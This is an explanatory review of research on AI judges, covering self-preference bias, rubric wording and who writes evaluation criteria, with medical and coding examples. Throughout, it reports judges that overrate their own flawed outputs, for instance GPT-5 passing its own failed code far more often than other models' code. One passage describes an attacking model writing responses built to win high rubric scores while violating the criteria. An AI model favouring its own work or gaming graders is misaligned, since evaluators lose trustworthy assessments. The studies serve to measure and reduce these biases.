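In 2025 Mahbub and Feng tried to hide authorship more directly, by using synonyms and paraphrasing to disguise answers to reading-comprehension questions. They wanted to find out whether self-preference would disappear with the surface cues. When Roytburg and colleagues reproduced this set-up with their control, two of the three judges had no excess self-preference to remove. These two were 6.5 and 7.6 points less likely to back their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. Disguising authorship could therefore change how often a judge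 votes for itself without reducing favouritism, so a fair test needs the control both before and after the rewriting.

Chae and colleagues went further and removed the models' own wording by having them select text instead of writing it. They gave ten models the same 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as an event or a setting. Each model picked 20 ingredients and repeated the task 30 times. The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four properties, including originality and coherence, without being told which model had made each one. The selections still reflected each model's preferences, and a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection half the time, compared with 10 percent by guessing.

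Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also scored its selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores, the average preference for their own selections was 0.003 points. Individual judges still differed considerably, with some favouring their own selections and others marking them down, as in the test with equally good answers.

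The second experiment showed that a label alone can create a preference. For each judge, the researchers paired selections that the judge had scored almost equally when it didn't know the author. They then labelled each one as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "your own selection" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points compared with the other label, while the true author had no detectable effect. All ten judges favoured selections labelled as their own, mostly by raising their usual scores for those and lowering them for selections labelled as another model's.

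The effect was smaller but still present when ten judges scored research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. A "your own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10 and lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1. Evaluators can easily avoid this bias by leaving authorship out of the prompt. That is harder when a model reviews its own draft as part of a longer task, because the conversation record shows who wrote it.

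Most of this evidence concerns wording or labels, and very little concerns reasoning. None of these experiments changed an answer's reasoning while keeping its wording and conclusion the same, so none measures whether a judge favours its own style of reasoning. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested models that reason at length, but they showed judges only the final answers. Chae and colleagues used selections that contain no reasoning, and they leave open whether their results apply to reasoning tasks.

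The closest evidence comes from a further check in which Roytburg and colleagues repeated their comparison using only substitute answers that had reached the same wrong conclusion as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise. A judge's extra votes for itself therefore don't seem to come merely from agreement with its own conclusion. They could still come from the intermediate steps or their wording.

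Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges backed their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and less often still when they were models trained to reason at length. After controlling for judge quality, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit from reasoning, and Qwen judges seemed to favour themselves more. Yang and colleagues found that written reasoning sometimes slightly increased the bias. The improvement Chen, Wei and colleagues saw may therefore have come mostly from judges working out the right answer, which is useful but doesn't make them impartial about the mistakes that remain.

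### Eight models rank medical answers

The most recent applied study, which Ansari and colleagues released in September 2026, tested current models on medicine. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions that American physicians had asked while treating patients. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order without model names. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model that writes better answers does not appear biased merely for ranking them highly.

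All eight judges favoured their own answers. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did (95 percent confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The bias persisted when the judges had no written criteria. It was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, in simulated consultations with patients, where it didn't clearly change with conversation length.

A judge that ranks at random pulls every answer towards the middle, so it overrates a weak model's answers and underrates a strong model's. Here, even the judges with the strongest answers ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did. Random error can't easily explain that result, which counts against the view that self-preference is nearly all confusion.

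The gap fits several other explanations. A judge might recognise its own style, find its own text predictable, or hold the medical beliefs expressed in the answer. In the last case, it could rank the answer highly because it agrees with advice that the other models reject. The measure also compares AI judges only with one another, so it doesn't show which ranking a clinician would accept. One of the seven outside judges always came from the same developer as the model that wrote the answer, which would make the gap look smaller if models favour answers from other models by their developer.

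When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each answer, the bias fell by 0.094 positions. A product name is a different kind of cue from the "your own selection" label, which may be why their effects seem to conflict. A judge may not treat the name as referring to itself, and names carry reputations. Chae and colleagues describe earlier work by Saraf and colleagues in which the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them. This made Claude appear to favour itself and Gemini appear to mark itself down, though reputation could explain both.

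A shift of 1.22 positions can reverse a close decision. If outside judges gave two chatbots average ranks of 3.5 and 4.2, they would recommend the first. With a shift of that size, the second chatbot, as judge, would rank its own answers at about 3.0 and recommend itself.

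## Whether fixed criteria stop a judge from favouring its own outputs

The judges that Ansari and colleagues tested ranked whole medical answers, so each judge could decide how much each strength or weakness counted. A rubric removes most of that freedom, because the judge only decides whether an answer meets each criterion. If favouritism works mainly through vague impressions of overall quality, grading with a fixed rubric should nearly eliminate it.

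### Twelve models grade one another

Researchers tested this in 2026 with 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude families. Each model did the same tasks and then graded the outputs of all 12, including its own, from prompts that didn't say which model wrote each output. The criteria came with three existing benchmarks, so the judges had no influence on them.

On two of the benchmarks, a program can determine the correct verdict. IFEval consists of requests with checkable conditions, such as writing the whole answer in lower case. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and each criterion is a unit test. The judge had to predict from the code whether it would pass, and the researchers compared that verdict with the result of running the test. A program can't check HealthBench's criteria, which doctors wrote. For the reference verdict there, the researchers used a majority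 vote of five of the judges, the largest model from each family.

The researchers concentrated on criteria that an output truly fails, because only there can a judge give undeserved credit. The overestimation rate is the share of these failures that the judge passes. A lenient judge has a high rate for everyone, so the measure of favouritism is a ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{overestimation rate on the judge's own outputs}}{\text{average overestimation rate on unrelated models' outputs}}$$

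Suppose a judge passes 12 percent of its own failures and 4 percent of unrelated models' failures. Its ratio is 3. The effect on scores also depends on how many failures there are. If the outputs fail a fifth of all criteria and every criterion counts equally, the judge's relative bonus to itself is

$$0.20 \times (0.12 - 0.04) = 0.016$$

or 1.6 points on a 100-point scale.

The actual ratios ranged from below 1 to above 20, as this selection shows.

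| Benchmark | Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-OSS-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| LiveCodeBench | Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |
| IFEval | GPT-5 | 21.9% | 14.9% | 1.47 |
| IFEval | Gemma 3 4B | 98.6% | 95.8% | 1.03 |
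| HealthBench | GPT-5 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 |
| HealthBench | Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios exceeded 1, most of them only slightly. Two were statistically significant, at 1.08 for the largest Gemma model and 1.30 for the largest Qwen model. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on seven errors among 32 failures, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53.

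The ratios were largest on LiveCodeBench, although its criteria are just as objective. Many judges also favoured related models there. When GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model, failed a test, GPT-5 marked the test as passed almost 12 times as often as when an unrelated model failed.

### What a ratio of 20 amounts to

GPT-5 had a ratio of 20 but still got about 97 percent of its LiveCodeBench verdicts right, because its own code failed only 337 of roughly 5,800 tests. As judge, it wrongly passed 128 of those failures, or 2.2 percent of all its verdicts on its own code. The ratio is so high mainly because GPT-5 almost never passed an unrelated model's failure.

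By the calculation above, this favouritism adds about 2.1 points to GPT-5's score if every test counts equally. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio was only 1.34, but its code failed 36 percent of the tests, so favouritism adds about 7.2 points to its score. Someone compiling a league table should therefore worry more about Maverick. For someone who uses GPT-5 to check its own code, the greater concern is the 38 percent of failures it misses, since testing it only on unrelated models' code would have led her to expect about 2 percent.

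A ratio near 1 doesn't by itself show that a judge is reliable either. The smallest Gemma model wrongly passed 141 of its own 143 failures on IFEval and nearly all of the other models' failures, so it was close to impartial but almost useless as a judge.

The comparison may be unfair to GPT-5, because strong models tend to make subtler mistakes. About 65 percent of GPT-5's failed tests came from code that the 12 judges together graded with less than 70 percent accuracy, compared with 19 percent for the smallest Gemma. The researchers therefore grouped outputs by how accurately all the judges had graded them and recalculated the ratios within each group. In the four groups between 50 and 90 percent accuracy, GPT-5's ratio was 13.7, 14.7, 7.4 and 0, from hardest to easiest, so the favouritism persisted in all but the easiest of these groups.

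A stricter check used only tests that both GPT-5 and another strong model had failed. GPT-5 passed its own failures 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet's and 12.3 times as often as those of the largest Qwen model. The intervals around these figures are wide, but both lie well above 1. GPT-5 had failed all of these tests itself, as in the control that Roytburg and colleagues devised, so inability to judge them can't easily explain the difference.

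GPT-5 could also miss its own bugs without being partial to its own style. If a mistaken assumption led it to write a bug, it can easily make the same assumption again when it reads the code, but it may not share the assumption behind another programmer's bug. Human programmers have the same trouble proofreading their own work.

There is some evidence that recognition matters too. The researchers asked the nine open-weight judges whether each output was their own. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs they correctly recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. The differences on the other two benchmarks were smaller. Familiar wording seemed less important, because the LiveCodeBench ratio was still 1.48 when the researchers compared only the outputs that each judge found most predictable. But these are correlations, and a model may recognise its code by the same features that make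 the bugs hard for it to detect.

More reasoning made the judges more accurate but not fairer. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet's accuracy rose from 84 to 92 percent when it reasoned before answering, and its ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.56. The higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean that it made more errors in its own favour, since reasoning may have removed more of its errors about other models.

### Separate verdicts and committees

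The researchers also gave judges the same criteria in other formats. Besides judging one criterion at a time, judges saw the whole list, reported an overall fraction such as "2/3", or picked the better of two answers. They favoured their own outputs significantly less when giving rubric verdicts than when comparing two answers.

One reason may be that a single wrong verdict about one line has a limited effect on the overall result. When two IFEval answers were compared by their line-by-line verdicts, between 88 and 98 percent of each judge's errors in its own favour turned a loss into a tie, and few turned a loss into a win. A judge asked directly which answer is better can make its own answer win with a single wrong verdict.

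A committee made up of the largest model from each family also helped on LiveCodeBench. The ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's code and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet's. On IFEval, none of the individual changes was significant.

Some of the remaining gap comes from GPT-5's own vote, which decides the verdict whenever the other four judges split evenly. Some of it probably reflects how subtle GPT-5's mistakes are. The judges' errors were also correlated. On tests that every generator had failed, where the only correct verdict was "failed", the judges agreed more often than chance would predict, so they must have been passing some of the same bad code.

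### Medical criteria

On HealthBench, GPT-5 favoured itself by 4.6 points out of 100. The researchers calculated this by subtracting the reference score from the score GPT-5 gave itself, then removing GPT-5's average leniency as a judge. Nine of the other 11 judges marked GPT-5 down relative to their own averages, so judges didn't generally overrate it. Random error is also an unlikely explanation, because it tends to lower a strong model's score.

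The smallest Gemma model gave itself the largest bonus, 10.9 points. But six other judges also overrated it by 3 to 5 points, so part of that bonus probably reflects how weak judges treat weak answers. The two Llama judges were less likely to pass their own failed answers than those of unrelated models, with ratios of 0.71 and 0.80.

These figures depend on a vote among models, one of which is GPT-5. When the researchers excluded each judge's family from the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-OSS-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26. Including models from the judge's family had therefore hidden some favouritism. Even without them, the vote could sometimes be wrong about GPT-5's answer when GPT-5 is right.

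Judges' bias towards their own outputs also varied with the kind of criterion. A statistical model of the HealthBench verdicts compared a judge's odds of wrongly crediting its own output with its odds of wrongly crediting other outputs. The ratio between these odds was about 2.2 times as large for criteria about emergency referrals as for criteria without a theme. The interval is wide, from 1.2 to 3.9, and the researchers warn that their method tends to make intervals too narrow. Still, the doctor's line about same-day assessment is an emergency-referral criterion, so the hospital shouldn't assume that the average ratio across all criteria applies to it.

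### Rubrics that contain the answer

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) found no detectable favouritism when newer models graded exam answers. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. All six versions then graded all the answers three times. Differences between the answers explained 95.6 percent of the variation in scores, and differences in the judges' overall strictness explained 0.2 percent. A separate check found no preference for the judge's own model family.

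In this experiment, "rubric" means the complete scoring standard, including the exam board's official answer where one exists. Lin removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. Agreement between judges, on a scale where 1 means they are interchangeable, was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer. Without the official answer, agreement fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4 percent of full marks. The detailed criteria added almost nothing once the judges had the official answer.

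This fits the LiveCodeBench results better than it first appears to. A judge with an official answer mostly compares two texts, while a judge of code has to work out what the code will do. The exam was also a weak test of favouritism. The models scored close to 87 percent on average, so a biased judge had few failures to overlook. Lin doesn't claim to rule out such bias in general.

A hospital can't write a reference answer to every question patients might ask, but for the most dangerous situations it could attach one to the criterion. In the father's case, that answer would be that he needs to see a doctor today and that watching him at home is not enough. The judge would then need less medical knowledge to recognise the chatbot's mistake.

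### How the wording steers the verdict

A fixed criterion may also bias the verdict in the same direction whatever the answer contains. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, grade four models' answers to HealthBench questions. They then trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of each criterion, without showing it the questions or answers.

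The classifier's accuracy was between 83 and 90 percent, but that figure is misleading because most verdicts were the same. For one of the four models, always guessing the more common verdict would have been right 89 percent of the time. Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure because it gives passes and failures equal weight, so always guessing the same verdict scores 50 percent. The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 80 and 88 percent.

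This is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Almost all chatbot answers use plain language, but few give the exact dose of an uncommon drug, so a classifier can predict the judge's verdicts on both criteria even if the judge reads every answer carefully.

Bagaria and colleagues recognised this problem and tested the judge more directly. For each of 493 criteria, another model wrote one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge got both right in 37.7 percent of the pairs, got both wrong in 17.8 percent, and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest. Random guessing would get both right 25 percent of the time, so this judge responded only weakly to the content of the answers. The researchers inspected the generated answers, but some may still have been faulty.

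They also kept the answers fixed and reversed the criteria. The judge changed its verdict as expected for 16.8 percent of one model's answers and 32.2 percent of another's. This result is harder to interpret, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, an answer that never mentions ibuprofen fails both a criterion that requires recommending it and one that requires warning against it. For the first model's answers, the judge gave a fail on both criteria in 82 percent of pairs, and some of those verdicts may have been correct.

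Better graders probably do better on the simplest tests. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu took answers already scored on HealthBench and WildBench, a benchmark of general requests, and damaged them by reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting sentences or adding irrelevant ones. Reversing the meaning lowered scores sharply. Irrelevant text had much less effect, and a score often fell by a quarter only after more than 35 percent of the sentences were changed.

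The judge's weak response to padding may come from the rubric. If no criterion penalises irrelevant material, a judge that follows the rubric exactly should leave the score unchanged. The test measures the judge and rubric together, so an evaluator has to read the criteria to find out which one caused the weak response.

A judge using a numbered scale may also be influenced by the numbers themselves, not just the descriptions attached to them. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the descriptions of quality but reversed the numbers, so that 1 rather than 5 meant "excellent". A judge that followed the descriptions would give the same scores once the reversed ones were converted back. Because judges don't always repeat their own scores, Kim and colleagues also ran the original scale twice. When grading summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its scores 97.7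 percent of the time on the original scale but matched them only 80.8 percent of the time after the reversal. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 86.2 and 81.9 percent.

Reversing the scale reduced agreement more than repetition did in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks, though in four of those the extra loss was no more than 2 percentage points. Verdicts of "met" or "failed" avoid numbered scales, but HealthBench has a similar reversal in criteria that describe a fault, where "met" counts against the answer. In the 12-model experiment, self-preference was slightly stronger on those criteria.

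More detailed instructions can reduce this sensitivity. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a method that turns a rubric into a locked scoring specification and later adjusts the distribution of the scores. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the method's results stayed fairly stable when the researchers reworded the criteria or reversed their order. This is evidence that the judge applied the criteria consistently, but these tests don't show whether it favours its own outputs.

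A rubric can lack a rule that the judge needs, however carefully the judge applies its lines. Suppose one answer about the father recommends same-day assessment in plain language but omits the advice about painkillers. Another gives all the painkiller advice in plain language but tells the daughter to wait. The first wins by 6 points to 5 under the doctor's weights, but the second wins by 3 to 2 if all four lines count equally. If the rubric gives no weights and the judge must name a winner, it has to choose the trade-off itself. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that a judge can then agree with a human evaluator even though the rubric supports neither verdict. A judge that shares the chatbot's priorities could favour the chatbot's answer here without misreading any of the criteria.

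### Rubric and judge as one instrument

These results make it hard to call a rubric reliable without naming the judge that will use it. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, treat the two as a single measuring instrument. If *J* is the judge and *r* the rubric, the score for a response *x* to a prompt *p* is

$$M_{J,r}(p,x) = J(p,x;r)$$

Changing either the judge or the rubric changes the measurement. In an example from the paper, a shop accepts returned electronics for 30 days, but a chatbot invents a 60-day limit. A judge using a rubric that asks for answers to be "helpful, factual, and clear" may still reward the chatbot's fluent but false answer.

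Roy and colleagues at Amazon compared six methods of writing rubrics. They checked whether the criteria were well formed, whether different judges agreed when using them, whether the scores predicted people's preferences, and how easily a bad answer could get a high score. No method came first on every measure.

For the last measure, an attacking model was given a criterion and wrote a response meant to score well while violating the criterion's purpose. An attack succeeded if the judge gave the response at least 7 out of 10 and another model, without access to the score, confirmed the violation. Agreement between judges did not reliably predict how well a rubric resisted these attacks. Judges using rubrics from a method called Inverse CAI had some of the highest agreement, 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but 52 percent of attacks on those rubrics succeeded. Agreement was lowest, at 0.32,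 with rubrics from another method, Auto-Rubric, yet only 30 percent of attacks on them succeeded.

A judge's agreement with itself doesn't show that it is fair, either. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the most repeatable, but it favoured the answer in one position about 62 percent of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. A judge with no position bias would have chosen each position 50 percent of the time.

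Roy and colleagues then revised their own rubrics by adding clauses about what not to reward, capping scores when an answer had certain faults, and replacing abstract terms with things a judge could observe. The attacks' success rate fell from 46.4 to 36.0 percent, while agreement between judges barely changed. Many of the loopholes remained open after the revisions, although the exact rates are uncertain because human reviewers confirmed only about 73 percent of the violations the checking model reported, and a stronger attacker might find more.

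The benefit of better wording also depended on the judge's ability to use it. In a separate repair, Roy and colleagues kept only the criteria that pointed towards the answers people preferred. The judges' average accuracy in predicting those preferences rose from 65.0 to 68.6 percent. But the smallest of the three judges, Qwen3-32B, did worse with the repaired rubric than with no rubric at all.

Fixing a criterion settles what the judge has to decide, but the accuracy of its decisions depends on how much it must still work out for itself. Even an objective criterion can leave it a lot to work out. Most judges showed little favouritism on IFEval's visible conditions, but some showed a great deal on unit tests that a program could have decided without error. Where such a program exists, the evaluator should run it instead of asking a model to predict the result.

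The doctor can't replace her line about same-day assessment with a program, but she can leave less of it to interpretation by specifying that the answer must tell the daughter to take her father to a doctor or emergency department today, and that watching him at home doesn't count. She could then grade a sample of answers herself and see how many true failures the judge passes, counting the related chatbot's failures separately from those of unrelated models. The sample has to include enough failures to compare the two. GPT-5's 32 failures on IFEval were too few to show whether it favoured itself, and a good chatbot might have to answer thousands of questions to produce a few hundred.

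## Whether it matters who writes the criteria

The doctor could make her criterion about same-day assessment more precise only because she had thought to include it. A test with thousands of questions needs a list of criteria for each one. A model can write these lists far more cheaply than doctors can, but the saving is worthwhile only if the lists include the criteria that matter.

### How physicians wrote HealthBench

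OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports. The benchmark has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. The physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with a median of 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). Each criterion describes something an answer might do and has a point value, which is negative for faults. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available.

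*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) reproduces one of these rubrics. A woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The rubric has 14 lines, and the positive ones add up to 75 points. Suppose an answer explains that the staff can arrange an urgent transfer (10 points), tells her to work with them on immediate transport (10), lists serious warning signs (9) and stresses that time is critical (9). It scores 38 out of 75, or 51 percent. If it also recommends pulling strongly on the baby's head, it loses 10 points and falls to 37 percent. Other lines cover what to do if the umbilical cord slips out first or if she bleeds heavily after the birth.

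### What model-written rubrics leave out

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy a judge loses when it writes its own criteria. Their benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a human verdict on which is better. They deliberately kept pairs that tend to mislead judges, for instance because the worse answer is longer or better formatted. Two annotators independently wrote criteria from the request alone, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, most of which had four to six yes-or-no checks. The annotators hadn't seen the answers, so the criteria were fixed from outside.

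Each judge then picked the better answer without a rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Random guessing would score 50 percent. Every judge did better after writing its own rubric, but usually by only a few points, and the human rubric added another 22 to 28 points. Using more compute to sample extra rubrics didn't close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57 percent with as many as 32 of its own rubrics, but reached 75.4 percent with only two criteria drawn at random from the human one.

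The model-written rubrics mostly lacked requirements that a request implies but doesn't state. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" and gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it failed an answer that asked for the rate and passed one that assumed 3 percent. The gap was widest on safety, where the model-written rubrics left out the conditions under which an answer should refuse. Gemini 3 Flash picked the better answer in 25.3 percent of the safety pairs with its own criteria and in 91.3 percent with the human ones, although there were only about 80 pairs.

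Zhang and colleagues also compared the lists line by line. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26 and 54 percent of the human criteria. Between 54 and 76 percent of the generated criteria matched no human one, and the researchers call these "hallucinations". That term is too harsh, because a 15-line rubric with all five human criteria and ten sensible extra ones would count as two-thirds hallucinated. The accuracy figures are better evidence that the generated rubrics missed something important, but they come from unusually difficult pairs, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary ones. People also supplied the verdicts that defined accuracy, which favours criteria written by people.

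Dhole and Agichtein found a similar shortfall when they compared rubrics by Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, with the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench. By an automatic similarity measure, 56 percent of the physicians' criteria had no adequate match in the model's rubrics. For the woman in labour, the model's rubric included urgent transfer and a list of warning signs, but omitted the particular emergencies and the role of on-site staff.

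Half of the model's ten lines for her question also had the wrong sign. One line, for example, subtracted 4 points if an answer "does not downplay the urgency". The positive lines add up to 17 points and the negative ones to −17, so a judge that applied the rubric literally would give a faultless answer zero. Errors like this may partly explain why physicians' answers averaged −0.035 under the model's rubrics and 0.366 under physicians' rubrics.

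The model did better when the researchers showed it the physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions. The share of missed criteria fell to 41 percent, and the correlation between scores from the two kinds of rubric rose from 0.43 to 0.55. But this method only works if experts have already written rubrics for similar questions.

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, try to do without expert-written rubrics. Their software has a model draft five rubrics, then checks each criterion against answers from a stronger and a weaker model. A criterion is promising if the stronger model meets it more often. The software also looks for gaps by writing answers that satisfy the rubric and asking a reviewer model what is wrong with them. Rankings of answers based on these rubrics were 9 percent closer to those from expert rubrics than the best rival method's rankings were. Tkachenko and colleagues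 still call expert rubrics the gold standard.

Their check assumes that the stronger model is better on every point that matters. The software compares five answers from the stronger model with three from the weaker one, and deletes a criterion if the stronger model's pass rate is more than 0.10 lower. Suppose one of the stronger model's five answers and one of the weaker model's three tell the father on warfarin to see a doctor the same day. The pass rates are 0.20 and 0.33, a difference of −0.13, so the software would delete the criterion for advice that could save his life.

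### Where experts fall short

Physicians' rubrics have faults too. In the rubric for the woman in labour, one line awards 7 points for telling her that light pressure may help if labour is prolonged. Another deducts 10 points for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions, so an answer could easily trigger both.

Physicians also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. HealthBench has rubrics for single conversations and 34 shared criteria that apply to many, and 186 of the physicians graded answers against the shared criteria. In most cases two physicians graded the same answer. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases, and in 25.8 percent when the criterion concerned emergency referrals. A single doctor's verdict on the line about same-day assessment is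 therefore a weaker reference than it looks, and the hospital should ask a second doctor to grade the same sample.

Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, so replacing a few harsh graders wouldn't help much. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, whereas real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. The hospital could remove some disagreement by stating in the test question whether the father is drowsy or vomiting, but most would remain, because missing information explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. The study covers how physicians apply shared criteria, and they may differ just as much when they write their own.

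*GAPS* (2025) objects that the people who weighted HealthBench's criteria gave no transparent reason for ranking one above another. It proposes generating rubrics automatically from authoritative clinical guidelines instead. A model writes the criteria, but their content comes from experts, and anyone who doubts a criterion can look up the guideline behind it. This is very different from a model writing its own idea of a good answer, so the source of a criterion's content matters more than who words it.

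### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

Even if experts write the first version of a rubric, a model might be able to repair it. When several judges disagree about a line, its wording may be unclear, and an editor model could clarify it without asking anyone. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested this with five judges: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They used news summaries, medical answers from HealthBench, and dialogues, all of which people had already graded.

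The editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, first split each rubric into separate lines. All five judges applied the lines to a small development set, and the editor rewrote those that had divided them most. It saw the disputed examples and the judges' reasons, but no human grades. The judges then scored other texts under six versions of the rubric:

- the original guidelines
- a published set of judging prompts
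- a version the editor had rewritten in one pass, without knowing where the judges disagreed
- the original split into a list of lines
- that list with the disputed lines clarified
- that list with an equal number of other lines clarified

The last version was a control that tested whether the editor's choice of lines mattered. Han and Kim wrote down their hypotheses and tests in a dated record before the main run, though not in an outside registry, and collected 129,770 verdicts and scores. The table shows how clarifying the disputed lines changed agreement compared with the original guidelines, with 95 percent confidence intervals. On each scale, 1 means perfect agreement.

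| Texts | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| Medical answers | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Dialogues | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On news summaries, the judges clearly agreed more with one another, but their agreement with the experts did not detectably change. Clarifying the disputed lines raised agreement among the judges by 0.074 more than clarifying the other lines did. On the other two sets of texts, no effect met the study's own criteria. The apparent fall in agreement with physicians was not significant after Han and Kim corrected for running nine tests.

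Judges can agree more without being more correct. Suppose the doctor's line had asked for "prompt" assessment, and she meant today. Two judges read it as today and three as this week, so on an answer that recommends a visit later in the week, only 4 of the 10 possible pairs of judges agree. If the editor changes "prompt" to either "same-day" or "within a week", all 10 pairs agree, but every verdict is right with the first wording and wrong with the second. The editor cannot determine from the verdicts which meaning the doctor intended, though she could settle it in a sentence. Han and Kim therefore suggest using disagreement to locate unclear lines, then a few human grades or the original instructions to decide what the lines mean.

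The study detected no change, but it can't rule out a small benefit. In HealthBench, the editor rewrote only 5 of the 34 shared criteria, which covered 15 percent of the graded cases. The editor also belongs to the same model family as three of the judges, so its wording may have suited them in particular.

Checking a revised rubric against human grades is safer, but the check can find problems only on the kinds of question it includes. *When Rubrics Backfire*, presented at a workshop of the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, describes natural-looking edits that passed standard validation but changed a judge's preferences in another subject area. Accuracy there fell by up to 27.9 percent, though most edits may do far less harm. If the hospital rewords its rubric and tests it only on questions about painkillers, it could miss a change in how the judge grades answers about head injuries.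 Anyone allowed to edit the rubric therefore has some control over the verdicts, even if an expert wrote the original and every edit passes its test.

### One model as author, judge and contestant

The benchmark *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, June 2026) ranks 21 models on their answers to open-ended questions from the entrance exams of two Brazilian universities. Sabiá-4, a Portuguese-language model from the company Maritaca AI, wrote the criteria and graded every answer, including its own. It scored 8.60 out of 10, and the winner, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 9.10. Maritaca supplied the credits that paid for the grading, and some of the researchers work there, as they disclose.

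Santos and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and offer two defences. The first is that Sabiá-4 derived the criteria from the exam boards' official answers. This is a substantial protection because the content comes from outside, as it does with clinical guidelines. But Sabiá-4 still decided how to divide each answer into criteria, and this affects the score because every criterion counts equally. In the paper's example, students must explain what the molecule ATP does when muscles contract. The official answer is that it supplies the energy to separate the cross-bridges between two proteins, actin and myosin. The three criteria are that ATP supplies energy, that the cross-bridges separate, and that the answer names both proteins. An answer that omits only the separation scores 6.67 out of 10. A teacher might reasonably have written two criteria, one for the energy and one for separating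 the cross-bridges between the two proteins, and the same answer would then have scored 5. The judge graded without seeing the official answer, so it couldn't detect whether a criterion had distorted that answer.

The second defence is a human validation study. Two reviewers graded five models' answers to 11 of the 880 questions, which gave 200 verdicts on individual criteria. The reviewers agreed with each other 94.5 percent of the time, and Sabiá-4 agreed with one reviewer 89.5 percent of the time and with the other 87 percent. Santos and colleagues conclude that there is no sign of systematic leniency towards any model family.

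The study supports a narrower conclusion, because the reviewers used the criteria that Sabiá-4 had written and so could find wrong verdicts but not bad criteria. The paper doesn't name the five models. If they didn't include Sabiá-4, the study can't show whether Sabiá-4 favoured itself. Even if they did, 200 verdicts come to about 40 per model, with perhaps four or five errors each, far too few to compare.

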